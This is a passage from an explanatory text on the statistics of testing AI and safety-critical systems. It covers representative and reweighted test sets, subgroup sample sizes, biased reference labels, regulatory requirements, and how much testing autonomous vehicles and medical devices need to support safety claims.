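In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller found six different uses of the phrase "representative sample". One was unsupported praise for the data. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard still found this use in 10 of the 108 papers that introduced datasets in a special track of NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. The documentation of one dataset of questions about time, drawn from Wikipedia, described it as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

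"Representative" more usefully means that the test set is a miniature of the population, with every relevant group in its true proportion. The error rate on such a test set is a sensible estimate of the error rate in the population.

"Representative" can also mean coverage, meaning that the test set includes every relevant kind of case, in whatever proportions the developer chooses. With such a set, the developer can claim to have tried the system on each kind of case and can compare results between kinds. The average score does not indicate performance in use, because it depends on how many cases of each kind the developer included.

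A test set can be used to estimate performance in use if every case in the population had a known, nonzero chance of selection. The set need not resemble the population, because the tester can weight the results to correct for cases that were over- or underrepresented. A simple random sample meets this condition and needs no weights, even when it happens to differ greatly from the population.

Coverage and likeness to the population often conflict. As one measure of coverage, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend the entropy −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of the set in category i. If 5% of the population is sick, a screening set with the same proportion scores 0.20 (using natural logarithms). A set in which half the people are sick scores 0.69, the highest possible value for two categories, but is very unlike that population.

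Of the 108 NeurIPS papers, 66 used "representative" to mean coverage and only 15 used it to mean a miniature, with some using both senses. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) describes a related usage by Buolamwini and Raji, whose "user-representative sets" contain equal numbers from each subgroup of users. The average score on a dataset that a machine-learning paper calls representative may therefore not predict performance in use.

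### Drawing the sample and reweighting it

In a simple random sample, every case in the frame has the same chance of selection. In a stratified sample, the developer divides the frame into groups called strata, for example by age and scanner, and draws at random within each. If each stratum's share of the sample matches its share of the frame, stratifying makes the estimate less variable, especially when the strata differ widely. Stratifying also lets the developer take extra cases from rare strata, as long as the developer later weights the results to correct for this.

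Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows what happens without the correction. A system recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and two testers each try it on 1,000 pictures. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. The other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. There are about four cats for every three dogs in Germany, so the accuracy there is

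(4/7) × 95% + (3/7) × 85% ≈ 90.7%.

Either tester could have reached this figure by weighting the results in the same way. In general, if stratum h makes up a share Pₕ of the population and the system's error rate in that stratum of the test set is R̂ₕ, the estimate for the population is

R̂ = Σ Pₕ R̂ₕ.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The tester with only 100 dogs has an imprecise figure for dogs, and that figure counts for three-sevenths of the corrected estimate. Although the tester used 1,000 pictures, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from a random sample of 335.

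Enriching a test set with rare cases works the same way. A random sample of 1,000 people for the screening test includes only 50 sick people, so the estimate of sensitivity has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If the developer instead draws 500 people at random from those with the disease and 500 from those without it, the margin shrinks to about 3 points. In this sample, System A from the earlier example flags 450 of the sick people and 29 of the healthy ones.

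To estimate performance at the true prevalence of 5%, the tester counts each sick person as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 of a person and each healthy one as 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The flagged group then contains 450 × 0.1 = 45 sick people and 29 × 1.9 ≈ 55 healthy ones, as in the random sample of 1,000. The tester can also weight the same results for a region where only one person in 200 is sick.

| | Enriched set, unweighted | Weighted to 5% sick | Weighted to 0.5% sick |
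|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Accuracy | 92.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| Share of those flagged who are sick | 94% | 45% | 7% |

Accuracy barely changes, but the last row changes greatly. A developer who advertised the unweighted 94% would lead doctors to trust almost every flag, even though 13 out of 14 flags in the low-prevalence region would be false alarms.

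The method works only if the sick people in the test set are like the sick people in the population. Suppose system A finds 78% of early-stage cases and 98% of late-stage ones. If 40% of real cases are at an early stage, its overall sensitivity is 90%. But if the developer collects the 500 sick people from a cancer ward where only 10% are at an early stage, the measured sensitivity is 96%. Weighting by prevalence does not correct this error. The developer would also have to record the stage of each case and weight by that, which would be impossible if the ward had no early cases.

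Health researchers have long combined oversampling with weights. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a study that predicted suicide attempts among American adults from a survey that deliberately included extra Black people, Hispanic people and adults aged 18 to 24. The researchers then weighted the data to match the civilian population.

### Subgroups

A correctly weighted average can still hide a group for which the system works badly. Suppose that 60 of the 500 sick people in the enriched set belong to a minority whose disease looks different on a scan. System A finds 35 of these 60 and 415 of the other 440. Its overall sensitivity is still 90%, but its sensitivity is 58% for the minority and 94% for the majority.

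Wiesbrock gives a more extreme case, a train that must detect people on the track and may miss no more than one in 100 million. The system misses one light-skinned person in ten billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average miss rate is within 1% of the limit, but dark-skinned people are 200 times as likely to be missed as light-skinned people. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit must hold for each group separately, with test cases drawn from the conditions that group encounters.

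Each subgroup then needs enough cases of its own. Wiesbrock uses a formula from the design of clinical trials. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the lower rate that the developer expects the system to achieve. The number of cases must be at least

n = (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²,

where α is the risk of rejecting a system that achieves p, β is the risk of accepting one whose failure rate is p₀, and the z values come from the normal distribution. With α at 20% and β at 5%, they are 0.84 and 1.64. If the failure in question is missing a sick person, the formula gives these numbers:

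| Highest acceptable miss rate | Expected miss rate | Sick people needed in each subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 83 |
| 2% | 1% | about 990 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | about 10,000 |

The 60 minority patients are therefore too few even for the most lenient of these limits. Minority patients make up 12% of the sick, who are 5% of the population, so a simple random sample would need almost 14,000 people to include 83 of them. Sampling that minority separately would require far fewer people.

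The number of people needed grows quickly when a developer combines characteristics. Two sexes, four age bands and three makes of scanner give 24 combinations. If each combination needs 83 sick people, the test set needs 1,992. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention a project to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The project could balance only one characteristic at a time because the combinations contained too few pictures.

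Testing many subgroups also makes it more likely that a sound system will fail at least one test by chance. With ten independent subgroups and a 20% risk of wrongly failing the test on each, this would happen about nine times in ten. Developers therefore have to choose the subgroups in advance, favouring those where they have reason to expect trouble or where an error would do the most harm, and allow for larger samples.

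### The reference standard

A representative sample is of little use if its labels are wrong. Suppose the clinic biopsies only the people its physicians flag. In the earlier example, the physicians found 40 of the 50 sick people, so the records count the other 10 as healthy. If system A flags 38 of the 40 and 7 of the 10, its recorded sensitivity is 38/40 = 95%, but its true sensitivity is 45/50 = 90%. The 7 sick people it caught that the physicians missed are recorded as false alarms. The physicians appear to have a sensitivity of 100% instead of 80%.

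A larger sample from the same records would give more precise results but contain the same errors. The clinic could avoid them by following up everyone, or a random sample of the people nobody flagged. When experts disagree about the answer, the developer also has to decide how to combine their opinions.

Sometimes the reference standard measures the wrong thing. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used one and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's future care, which its makers treated as a stand-in for need. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White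 patients.

Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, the software assesses 70 million patients a year in the United States, and its algorithm predicted costs accurately. It would therefore have done well in a test against later bills, but the disparity appeared when the researchers compared its scores with patients' health, including their number of active chronic conditions.

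An algorithm can predict patients' costs perfectly and still exclude every seriously ill patient in one group from a care programme. Suppose two groups, X and Y, each contain 100 seriously ill and 200 moderately ill patients. A health system spends $20,000 on each seriously ill patient in X and $14,000 on each moderately ill one, but only $12,000 and $8,400 on the corresponding patients in Y. If the algorithm fills 200 places on the programme with the patients who have the highest predicted costs, it chooses the 100 seriously ill patients in X and then 100 moderately ill ones, also in X.

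This algorithm makes no errors in either group when tested against cost, so even a subgroup test would find nothing wrong. But it misses half of the seriously ill people who need help, including all of those in Y. Random sampling cannot prevent this kind of mistake, because even a perfectly representative sample can have labels that misrepresent what patients need.

Cost is a convenient label because billing systems record it for everyone, whereas severity of illness takes work to measure. A developer who has to use such a substitute can at least check it against a better measure on a smaller random sample, separately for each group.

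### Independence, locking and documentation

After collecting the cases and answers, the developer checks the test set for overlap with the training data. Comparing patient numbers, dates and sites will find scans from the same person or hospital, and comparing the images will find copies. This check is much harder when the model was trained on a large part of the internet, and the training data may already contain the test cases or near copies of them (contamination).

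Before the first run, the developer locks the test set by fixing everything that could later be changed to improve the score: the list of cases, the correct answers, the rules for excluding a case, the threshold, the measures and the subgroups. Somebody outside the development team keeps the data and logs each run. A developer who may drop "unreadable" scans after seeing the system's answers will tend to classify the scans it got wrong as unreadable. If one of the set's "correct" answers turns out to be wrong after locking, it should be corrected in a new version of the set and every system compared on that set should be rescored, because a developer who rechecks only the cases the system failed will find only the errors that lowered its score.

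Documentation lets other people judge whether the set suits their purpose. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard questionnaire that includes questions about the larger set a sample came from, how the sampling worked and how the makers verified that the sample was representative. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also recommend stating the original population, the purpose of the sampling and which sense of "representative" is meant. All 108 of the NeurIPS papers gave some information about their sampling method, so the common failing is to leave out what the sample was supposed to represent.

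### Modelling the domain when there is no list to sample from

Unlike a hospital, which has a register of its patients, a railway has no register of everything that could happen in front of a train. Wiesbrock therefore proposes writing a probabilistic model of the operational design domain and drawing test cases from it.

The modeller begins with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur and their properties. In the railway example, a line may be urban, regional, freight or high-speed, and its track consists of three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. These properties divide all possible situations into classes. The modeller then has to specify how often each class occurs, but there are far too many combinations to do this by hand.

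The modeller supplies only the overall frequency of each property, such as 10% urban lines and 40% freight lines, and simple rules for how properties depend on each other. For example, high-speed lines have longer and straighter sections, and snow does not fall in hot weather. An algorithm then computes a joint distribution that keeps the stated frequencies and follows the rules as closely as those frequencies allow. Software draws cases from this distribution and fills in the details, so a "fast" train might become one travelling at 87 km/h. A simulator then turns each case into images.

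A tester can use the same model to correct the results from an old test set. The tester assigns each existing case to a class, compares each class's share of the set with its share in the model, and reweights the results. This works only if the old set has cases in every class that matters, and it changes the statistical precision of the result, as it did for the tester with too few dogs.

Ideally, the modeller would keep splitting classes until the system fails equally often throughout each one. Wiesbrock concedes that realistic resources hardly allow this, but argues that any approximation of the population is better than none. That last claim seems too strong. Suppose a detector misses 10% of obstacles in fog and 0.1% otherwise. If fog makes up 1% of the model's cases, the estimated miss rate is about 0.2%. If fog actually occurs 5% of the time, the true rate is about 0.6%, and simulating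 more cases from the model would not reveal the difference.

The method's main advantage is that it puts such assumptions in writing, so a meteorologist could correct the figure for fog. But it is at an early stage, and the railway model is a sketch in which cars do not slow down before a crossing. An earlier research project used a rudimentary model to produce test scenes for an object detector, but Wiesbrock leaves a thorough trial on a concrete AI system and a comparison with conventional testing for future work.

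### Testing with chosen hard cases

Even a perfectly representative sample contains few rare events. If a dangerous situation arises once in 100,000 journeys, a random sample of 10,000 journeys has about a 10% chance of including it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues therefore want developers to design test cases for foreseeable problems and to rank failures by severity. For example, a self-driving car that misidentifies a can on the road makes a much less serious mistake than one that misidentifies a pedestrian.

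They compare this with unit testing in software engineering, where a programmer checks a small piece of code for particular failures. For a learned system, the tester might make a small change to an input that should not affect the answer, such as adding a typo to a sentence. As early as 1986, Guida and Mauri proposed testing language systems with a random sample of inputs and, separately, with many rewordings of the same sentence. Rostamzadeh and colleagues also recommend testing the model together with the system's other components, because errors can compound in ways that do not show up when each part is tested alone.

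Wiesbrock is sceptical of individual counterexamples because testers can always find some input that fools a neural network. But that is a weak reason to ignore a whole type of failure that would kill someone, even if the situation is rare.

The practical solution is to keep the hard cases separate from the random sample. The tester chose them for their difficulty, so a 30% failure rate on them does not estimate how often the system will fail in use, and mixing them into the random sample without weights would bias the average. Hard cases need their own pass marks, based on how bad each failure would be. They cover only situations the tester thought of, so a system that passes them all may still be unsafe in others.

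Language models accept almost any text, so deliberately chosen cases make up more of the test. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, sorts the risks into six categories, including factual errors, privacy leaks and deliberate misuse, and assigns each its own tests. These tests cover the known risks but do not estimate how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

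### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires representative data for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 10, training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must have appropriate statistical properties for the people the system is intended to be used on, and must reflect the particular setting, including its geography. Providers must also examine the data for possible biases and identify gaps.

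The article sets no sample sizes and does not define "representative". Either a miniature of the population or a weighted, enriched set could satisfy the wording, and the provider will have to justify its choice by the system's intended purpose.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under EU product-safety law.

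In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale. Its most detailed advice on test data, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is a draft with non-binding recommendations. Under the draft, a device's labelling should give the sources of the test data, the study sites, the sample size, the reference standard and the performance criteria set in advance. The FDA also recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates and results for important subgroups, generally defined by patient characteristics (such as age, sex, race and severity of disease), geographic site and equipment.

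Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* highlights two further recommendations, that the test data come from different sites than the training data and that the manufacturer not clean them. Both make the test more like real use, where the device will receive uncleaned scans from new hospitals. But a few new sites are not a random sample of all the hospitals that might buy the device, so the manufacturer still has to show that the test sites resemble those hospitals.

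The FDA has been slow to publish the final version of the guidance. An FDA agenda put it on the "B-list" of planned documents, and Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that guidance on AI was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

The FDA is considering a different approach for devices built on generative AI. It published a non-binding discussion paper in August (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency considers it impractical to test every possible input to such a device. The agency instead proposes a process closer to the way clinicians qualify, with a broad assessment of knowledge, safety and communication, followed by evidence that the device works under real or clinically representative conditions. A manufacturer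 might provide that evidence from past patients' records or, where the risk warrants it, from a trial. Either way, the manufacturer would still have to decide which patients to include and what counts as a correct answer.

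## How much testing a claim needs

A representative, correctly labelled test set can still be too small to support the claim a developer wants to make. The number of cases needed depends mostly on how rare the failure is. The calculation is simplest when the system never fails during the test.

### Tests without a failure

If a system fails on a proportion p of cases, it passes n independent test cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

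(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A system that passes all 300 cases therefore has an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate, meaning that a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. This does not make it 95% likely that the system's failure rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what was known about the system beforehand. The test provides little information about rates far below 1%. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases would pass all 300 about three times in four, and one that fails once in a million would almost always pass.

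One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. With one failure in 300 cases, the developer can claim only that the failure rate is below 1.6%, and would have needed about 470 cases to claim that it is below 1%.

### Deaths per mile

Fatal crashes are so rare that the same rule requires a very large amount of testing. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a paper by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, treats each mile as an independent test case and calculates how far automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that. They would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the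 requirement to about 435 million miles.

This is the least demanding of the three questions they asked:

| Miles needed, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
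| To show a rate 20% lower, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from the random variation in the number of deaths. If a fleet has x deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. A margin of 20% therefore requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

For the last row, let λ₀ be the human rate and λ the vehicles' true rate. The required mileage is

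n = λ × [(z₁₋α + z₁₋β) / (λ₀ − λ)]²,

where α is the risk of passing vehicles that are no better than people, β is the risk of failing vehicles that really have the lower rate, and the z values again come from the normal distribution. Power is 1 − β, the chance that the better vehicles pass. With α at 5% and power at only 50%, showing a 20% improvement takes 5 billion miles. Raising the power to 80% brings it to 11 billion. Versions of the paper differ on this point, and other authors cite it for either number. If the vehicles were only 5% safer than people, the requirement would be 215 billion miles.

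Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on a human rate that is neither known precisely nor fixed. Kalra and Paddock point out that many injuries and crashes go unreported, and that the American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. They conclude that test-driving alone cannot show before release that the vehicles are safe enough.

Some critics object to the fleet size used in the 400-year estimate. In a mailing-list exchange, Jones (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but running that many cars is closer to a general release than to a pre-release test.

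Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects to using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Using an exact method for zero to ten fatal crashes, Young finds that millions of miles are usually enough, although 1.9 billion would be needed in Sweden, where fatal crashes are already very rare. The two papers disagree less than it seems. Young requires only that the vehicles' fatal crash rate be lower than the human rate, and Kalra and Paddock's answer to their easiest question is also in the millions. Their figures reach the billions when they require a precise estimate or proof of a modest improvement.

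Another objection is that some miles are harder than others. The website Driverless Future notes that interstate highways accounted for about a quarter of American driving in 2015 but only about 12% of fatal crashes. Human drivers on interstates therefore have about half the average rate of fatal crashes, so a developer whose cars drove 275 million miles there without a death would not have shown that they were as safe as human drivers even on those roads. Showing that would take roughly 570 million miles.

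### Tests that allow some failures

Where failures are more common and test cases are easy to obtain, a test can allow some failures and still support a strong claim. Kläs and colleagues want 99.99% confidence that their stop-sign detector misses no more than 0.2% of signs. If the detector misses none, about 4,600 images are enough. With 100,000 images, it must miss fewer than 149.

A detector right at the limit would miss 200 of the 100,000 on average. The number would vary from test to test with a standard deviation of about 14, so a result below 149 would be extremely unlikely. The gap between 149 and 200 is needed for such high confidence. Allowing for driving outside Germany tightens the target to 0.15%, and the detector can then miss only about 105.

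To pass the test reliably, the detector needs to be somewhat better than the target. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.15% comfortably meets the original target, but it would miss 150 images on average and fail the test about half the time. To pass 19 times in 20, it would need a true miss rate of about 0.13%.

All of this assumes that the 100,000 images are independent. Suppose instead that they are 20 video frames of each of 5,000 signs, and that the detector either finds a sign in every frame or misses it in all of them. The test then has only 5,000 independent cases, and the detector can pass only if it misses no signs. The same problem affects vehicle data. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) remark that successive decisions by a vehicle's safety monitor may depend on each other, so independence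 is at best an approximation.

### Showing that a system is no worse than people

If a machine is exactly as good as people, the improvement formula gives no answer, because λ₀ − λ is zero. Since no test can establish exact equality, a non-inferiority test checks whether any shortfall in the machine's performance is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The tester assumes that the shortfall is at least as large as the margin and looks for evidence against this.

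Suppose one group of people has scans read by physicians and another has them read by a machine, and both readers truly find 85% of the cancers. The margin is 5 percentage points. The tester accepts a 2.5% risk of passing a machine that falls short by the full margin and wants an 80% chance of passing this one. The number of people with cancer needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 800.

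The machine then passes if its measured sensitivity is no more than about 1.5 points below the physicians'. The remaining 3.5 points allow for chance.

If six people in every 1,000 screened have cancer, each group needs about 133,000 people to include 800 with cancer. Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples both numbers. The numbers also depend heavily on the machine's true sensitivity, which has to be guessed. If it is 87%, about 390 cancers per group are enough, but if it is 83%, the test needs about 2,300.

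Developers sometimes run an ordinary comparison on a few cases, find no significant difference and claim that the machine is as good as people. With 50 cancers per group, such a comparison would miss a drop in sensitivity from 85% to 75% about three times in four. A small sample does not make a non-inferiority test easier to pass, because the machine passes only if the data rule out a large shortfall.

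Kalra and Paddock mention that a non-inferiority test could reduce the test mileage vehicles need. By their formula, vehicles that are really 20% safer than human drivers need 11 billion miles to show that they are safer at all. If they only had to show that they are no more than 20% more dangerous, they would need about 2.8 billion miles. The formula does not determine whether regulators should accept such a margin for deaths.

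Having the physicians and the machine read the same scans, a paired design, greatly reduces the numbers. Some cancers are hard to see and some are obvious, so two separate groups may differ because one of them happened to get more of the hard ones. In a paired design, both readers face the same mixture. Cancers that both find or both miss do not affect the difference in sensitivity, and only the cancers on which the readers disagree add random variation. If d is the share of cancers on which they disagree, and their true sensitivities are equal, the number needed is

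n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / 0.05².

Suppose both readers miss the same 10% of cancers, and each misses a further 5% that the other finds. Then d is 10%, and about 314 cancers are enough, compared with 1,600 across the two separate groups. The developer has to screen about 52,000 people instead of 267,000. The reduction is smaller when the readers' mistakes overlap less. If they miss cancers independently, d rises to 25.5% and the paired test needs 800 cancers, half as many as the separate groups need.

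### The older results on very reliable software

Software engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before driverless cars. Civil aviation often requires that a catastrophic failure be less likely than one in a billion per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculate that a system that just meets this requirement still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in the life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and each aircraft has many such systems.

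In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out how long a test of such software would take. If the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time to a failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but the tester would see only one failure on average, too few for a reliable estimate.

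Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as testers removed six bugs. Assuming the trend continued, they calculated that the program would meet the aviation target once 23 bugs were removed. But each successive bug causes failures less often, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

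Littlewood and Strigini approached the question through Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as having a probability distribution and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, the probability that it survives another t hours after running for t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. An observer would have to watch the system run for a billion hours without failing before giving it an even chance of running for another billion.

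Both papers concern what a tester can demonstrate before use. They do not show that such software is unsafe, or that highly reliable software cannot exist. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

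Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, and a tester can do little to speed this up. But if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the million-year test would take 16 months. Many learned systems fit this exception. A clinic may send a cancer model 50 scans a day, while a computer can quickly run the model on a million stored scans. The obstacle is then getting a million correctly labelled scans. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in all cases.

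### Prior evidence

One reply to these results is that engineers already know something about the vehicle, because they have designed it carefully, tested its parts and run it in simulation. A Bayesian calculation can take this knowledge into account, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could justify all of those probabilities. When the test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on which probabilities were chosen.

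Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for much less: how confident they are that the vehicle meets an engineering goal, and a failure rate that no vehicle could beat. Such a limit exists because even perfect software cannot prevent a burst tyre. Of all the sets of beliefs that fit these two statements, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

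Let p be the human death rate per mile and ε the engineering goal, here one-hundredth of p. For a test without deaths, the least favourable beliefs put all the confidence at ε and all the doubt just above p. Driving n miles without a death then multiplies the odds in the vehicle's favour by about

e^((p − ε)n).

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as people requires odds of 19 to 1, so the odds must grow by a factor of 19/9. This takes 69 million miles, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs the odds to grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

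This does reduce the testing needed, but the driving adds little to the conclusion. Before the test, the first assessor was 90% confident that the vehicle was a hundred times safer than people. The 69 million miles raised their confidence that it was at least as safe as people from 90% to 95%. The conclusion also assumes that the evidence from before the road test justifies the initial 90%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a separate safety system that stops the car. This system might use no machine learning and be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. Confidence could also come from experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%,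 a company would need eight earlier vehicles that had all proved a hundred times safer than people, and no company has such a record.

The method also requires many more miles when people die. Zhao and colleagues find that a fleet with 43 deaths must drive 79 billion miles to support a claim that its death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, while Kalra and Paddock calculate 5 billion. The method can never support a claim that the rate is lower than the engineering goal, however far the vehicle drives, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

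In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose a way to obtain prior evidence for image classifiers. They measure how often small changes to an input wrongly change the classifier's answer, then weight the results by how often each kind of input occurs in use, which requires knowing the deployment population.

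Poor records can undermine a Bayesian argument even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that decides whether a vehicle's planned move is safe. The monitor can raise a false alarm or overlook a danger, but a log may record only that it made a mistake, without saying which kind. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who chooses the most pessimistic beliefs that fit the incomplete log can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

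### Simulation weighted towards rare events

Another way to reduce the amount of test driving is to make dangerous situations more common in a simulator, then weight the results to correct for this. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and the same kind of weighting is used with a test set enriched with sick people.

Suppose that another car cuts in dangerously once in 100,000 journeys, and that the automated vehicle crashes in 1% of these cases. It then has one such crash in ten million journeys. Observing 50 of them on the road would take about 500 million journeys. A tester could instead run 10,000 simulated journeys, with a dangerous cut-in in half of them, and see about 50 crashes. Each simulated cut-in stands for 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002 of a real one, so the estimated crash rate is

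50 × 0.00002 / 10,000 = one in ten million.

The 10,000 simulated journeys give about as precise an estimate as the 500 million real ones if the simulator is accurate. As in the railway model, the assumed frequency of cut-ins must be correct. Simulated drivers must also behave like real ones, and simulated cameras must fail when real cameras would.

By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, which exceeds Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion. Simulated miles could replace road miles only if somebody had shown that the simulator reproduces what happens on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) takes a first step towards a formal argument of this kind. It also compares testing on selected risky scenarios with accumulating miles, and finds that neither is always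 better.

### Less severe events as proxies

Driverless Future argues that the main flaw in Kalra and Paddock's case is its focus on deaths. Injury crashes are about 50 times as common as fatal ones, so a vehicle needs to drive only 5.4 million miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that it matches the human rate. The site also argues that a car much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too.

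That is a reasonable first guess, but it assumes that deaths fall in proportion to injuries when a machine takes over the driving. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers have about one death for every 71 reported injuries. Suppose an automated vehicle avoids most low-speed collisions and has half as many injuries per mile as human drivers, but occasionally fails to detect a stationary lorry at high speed, and so has one death for every 30 injuries. Its death rate would be 1.28 per 100 million miles, higher than the human rate of 1.09.

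About 16 million miles would be enough to show that this vehicle causes fewer injuries than people do. It would cause an average of 0.2 deaths over that distance, so the test would probably end with a significant reduction in injuries and no deaths. Testers use injuries as a proxy to avoid waiting for deaths, but without that wait they can't measure how many deaths occur per injury when the machine drives. The argument that fewer injuries mean fewer deaths is stronger if engineers can sort the crashes by cause and speed and show that the vehicle has fewer of the kinds that kill people.

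### What a software update does to the count

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same during and after the test. Developers often update learned systems, and strictly speaking each update creates a different system with its own failure rate. If Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars received new software every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. If no deaths occurred in those miles, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 164 deaths per 100 million miles, or 150 times the human rate.

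Driverless Future cites updates as a reason for optimism, because fleet-wide repairs should lower the failure rate over time. Most updates probably do lower it. But a correction can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. The only way they see to become confident that a correction has not made the system worse is to run the new version for a long time. In a learned system, for example, retraining on pictures of closed roads may change parameters that also help the car recognise cyclists.

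How much of the earlier count survives depends on how confident an assessor can be that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate this for a vehicle whose old version has driven the 69 million miles from the earlier example without a death:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

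With 80% confidence, the new version needs more driving than the old one did, because testing of the old version started from 90% confidence that it met the engineering goal, whereas the assessor believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old. If the engineers could repeat their original safety checks on the new version, they might justify the same initial confidence, and 69 million miles would be enough.

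Updates are a smaller problem when developers can test a system on stored cases, since running a new cancer model on the old test set takes little time. But once they have adjusted the model in response to the results, the 3/n rule no longer applies to that test set, so a claim about the latest version needs new cases.

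## Comparing machines and people on the same cases

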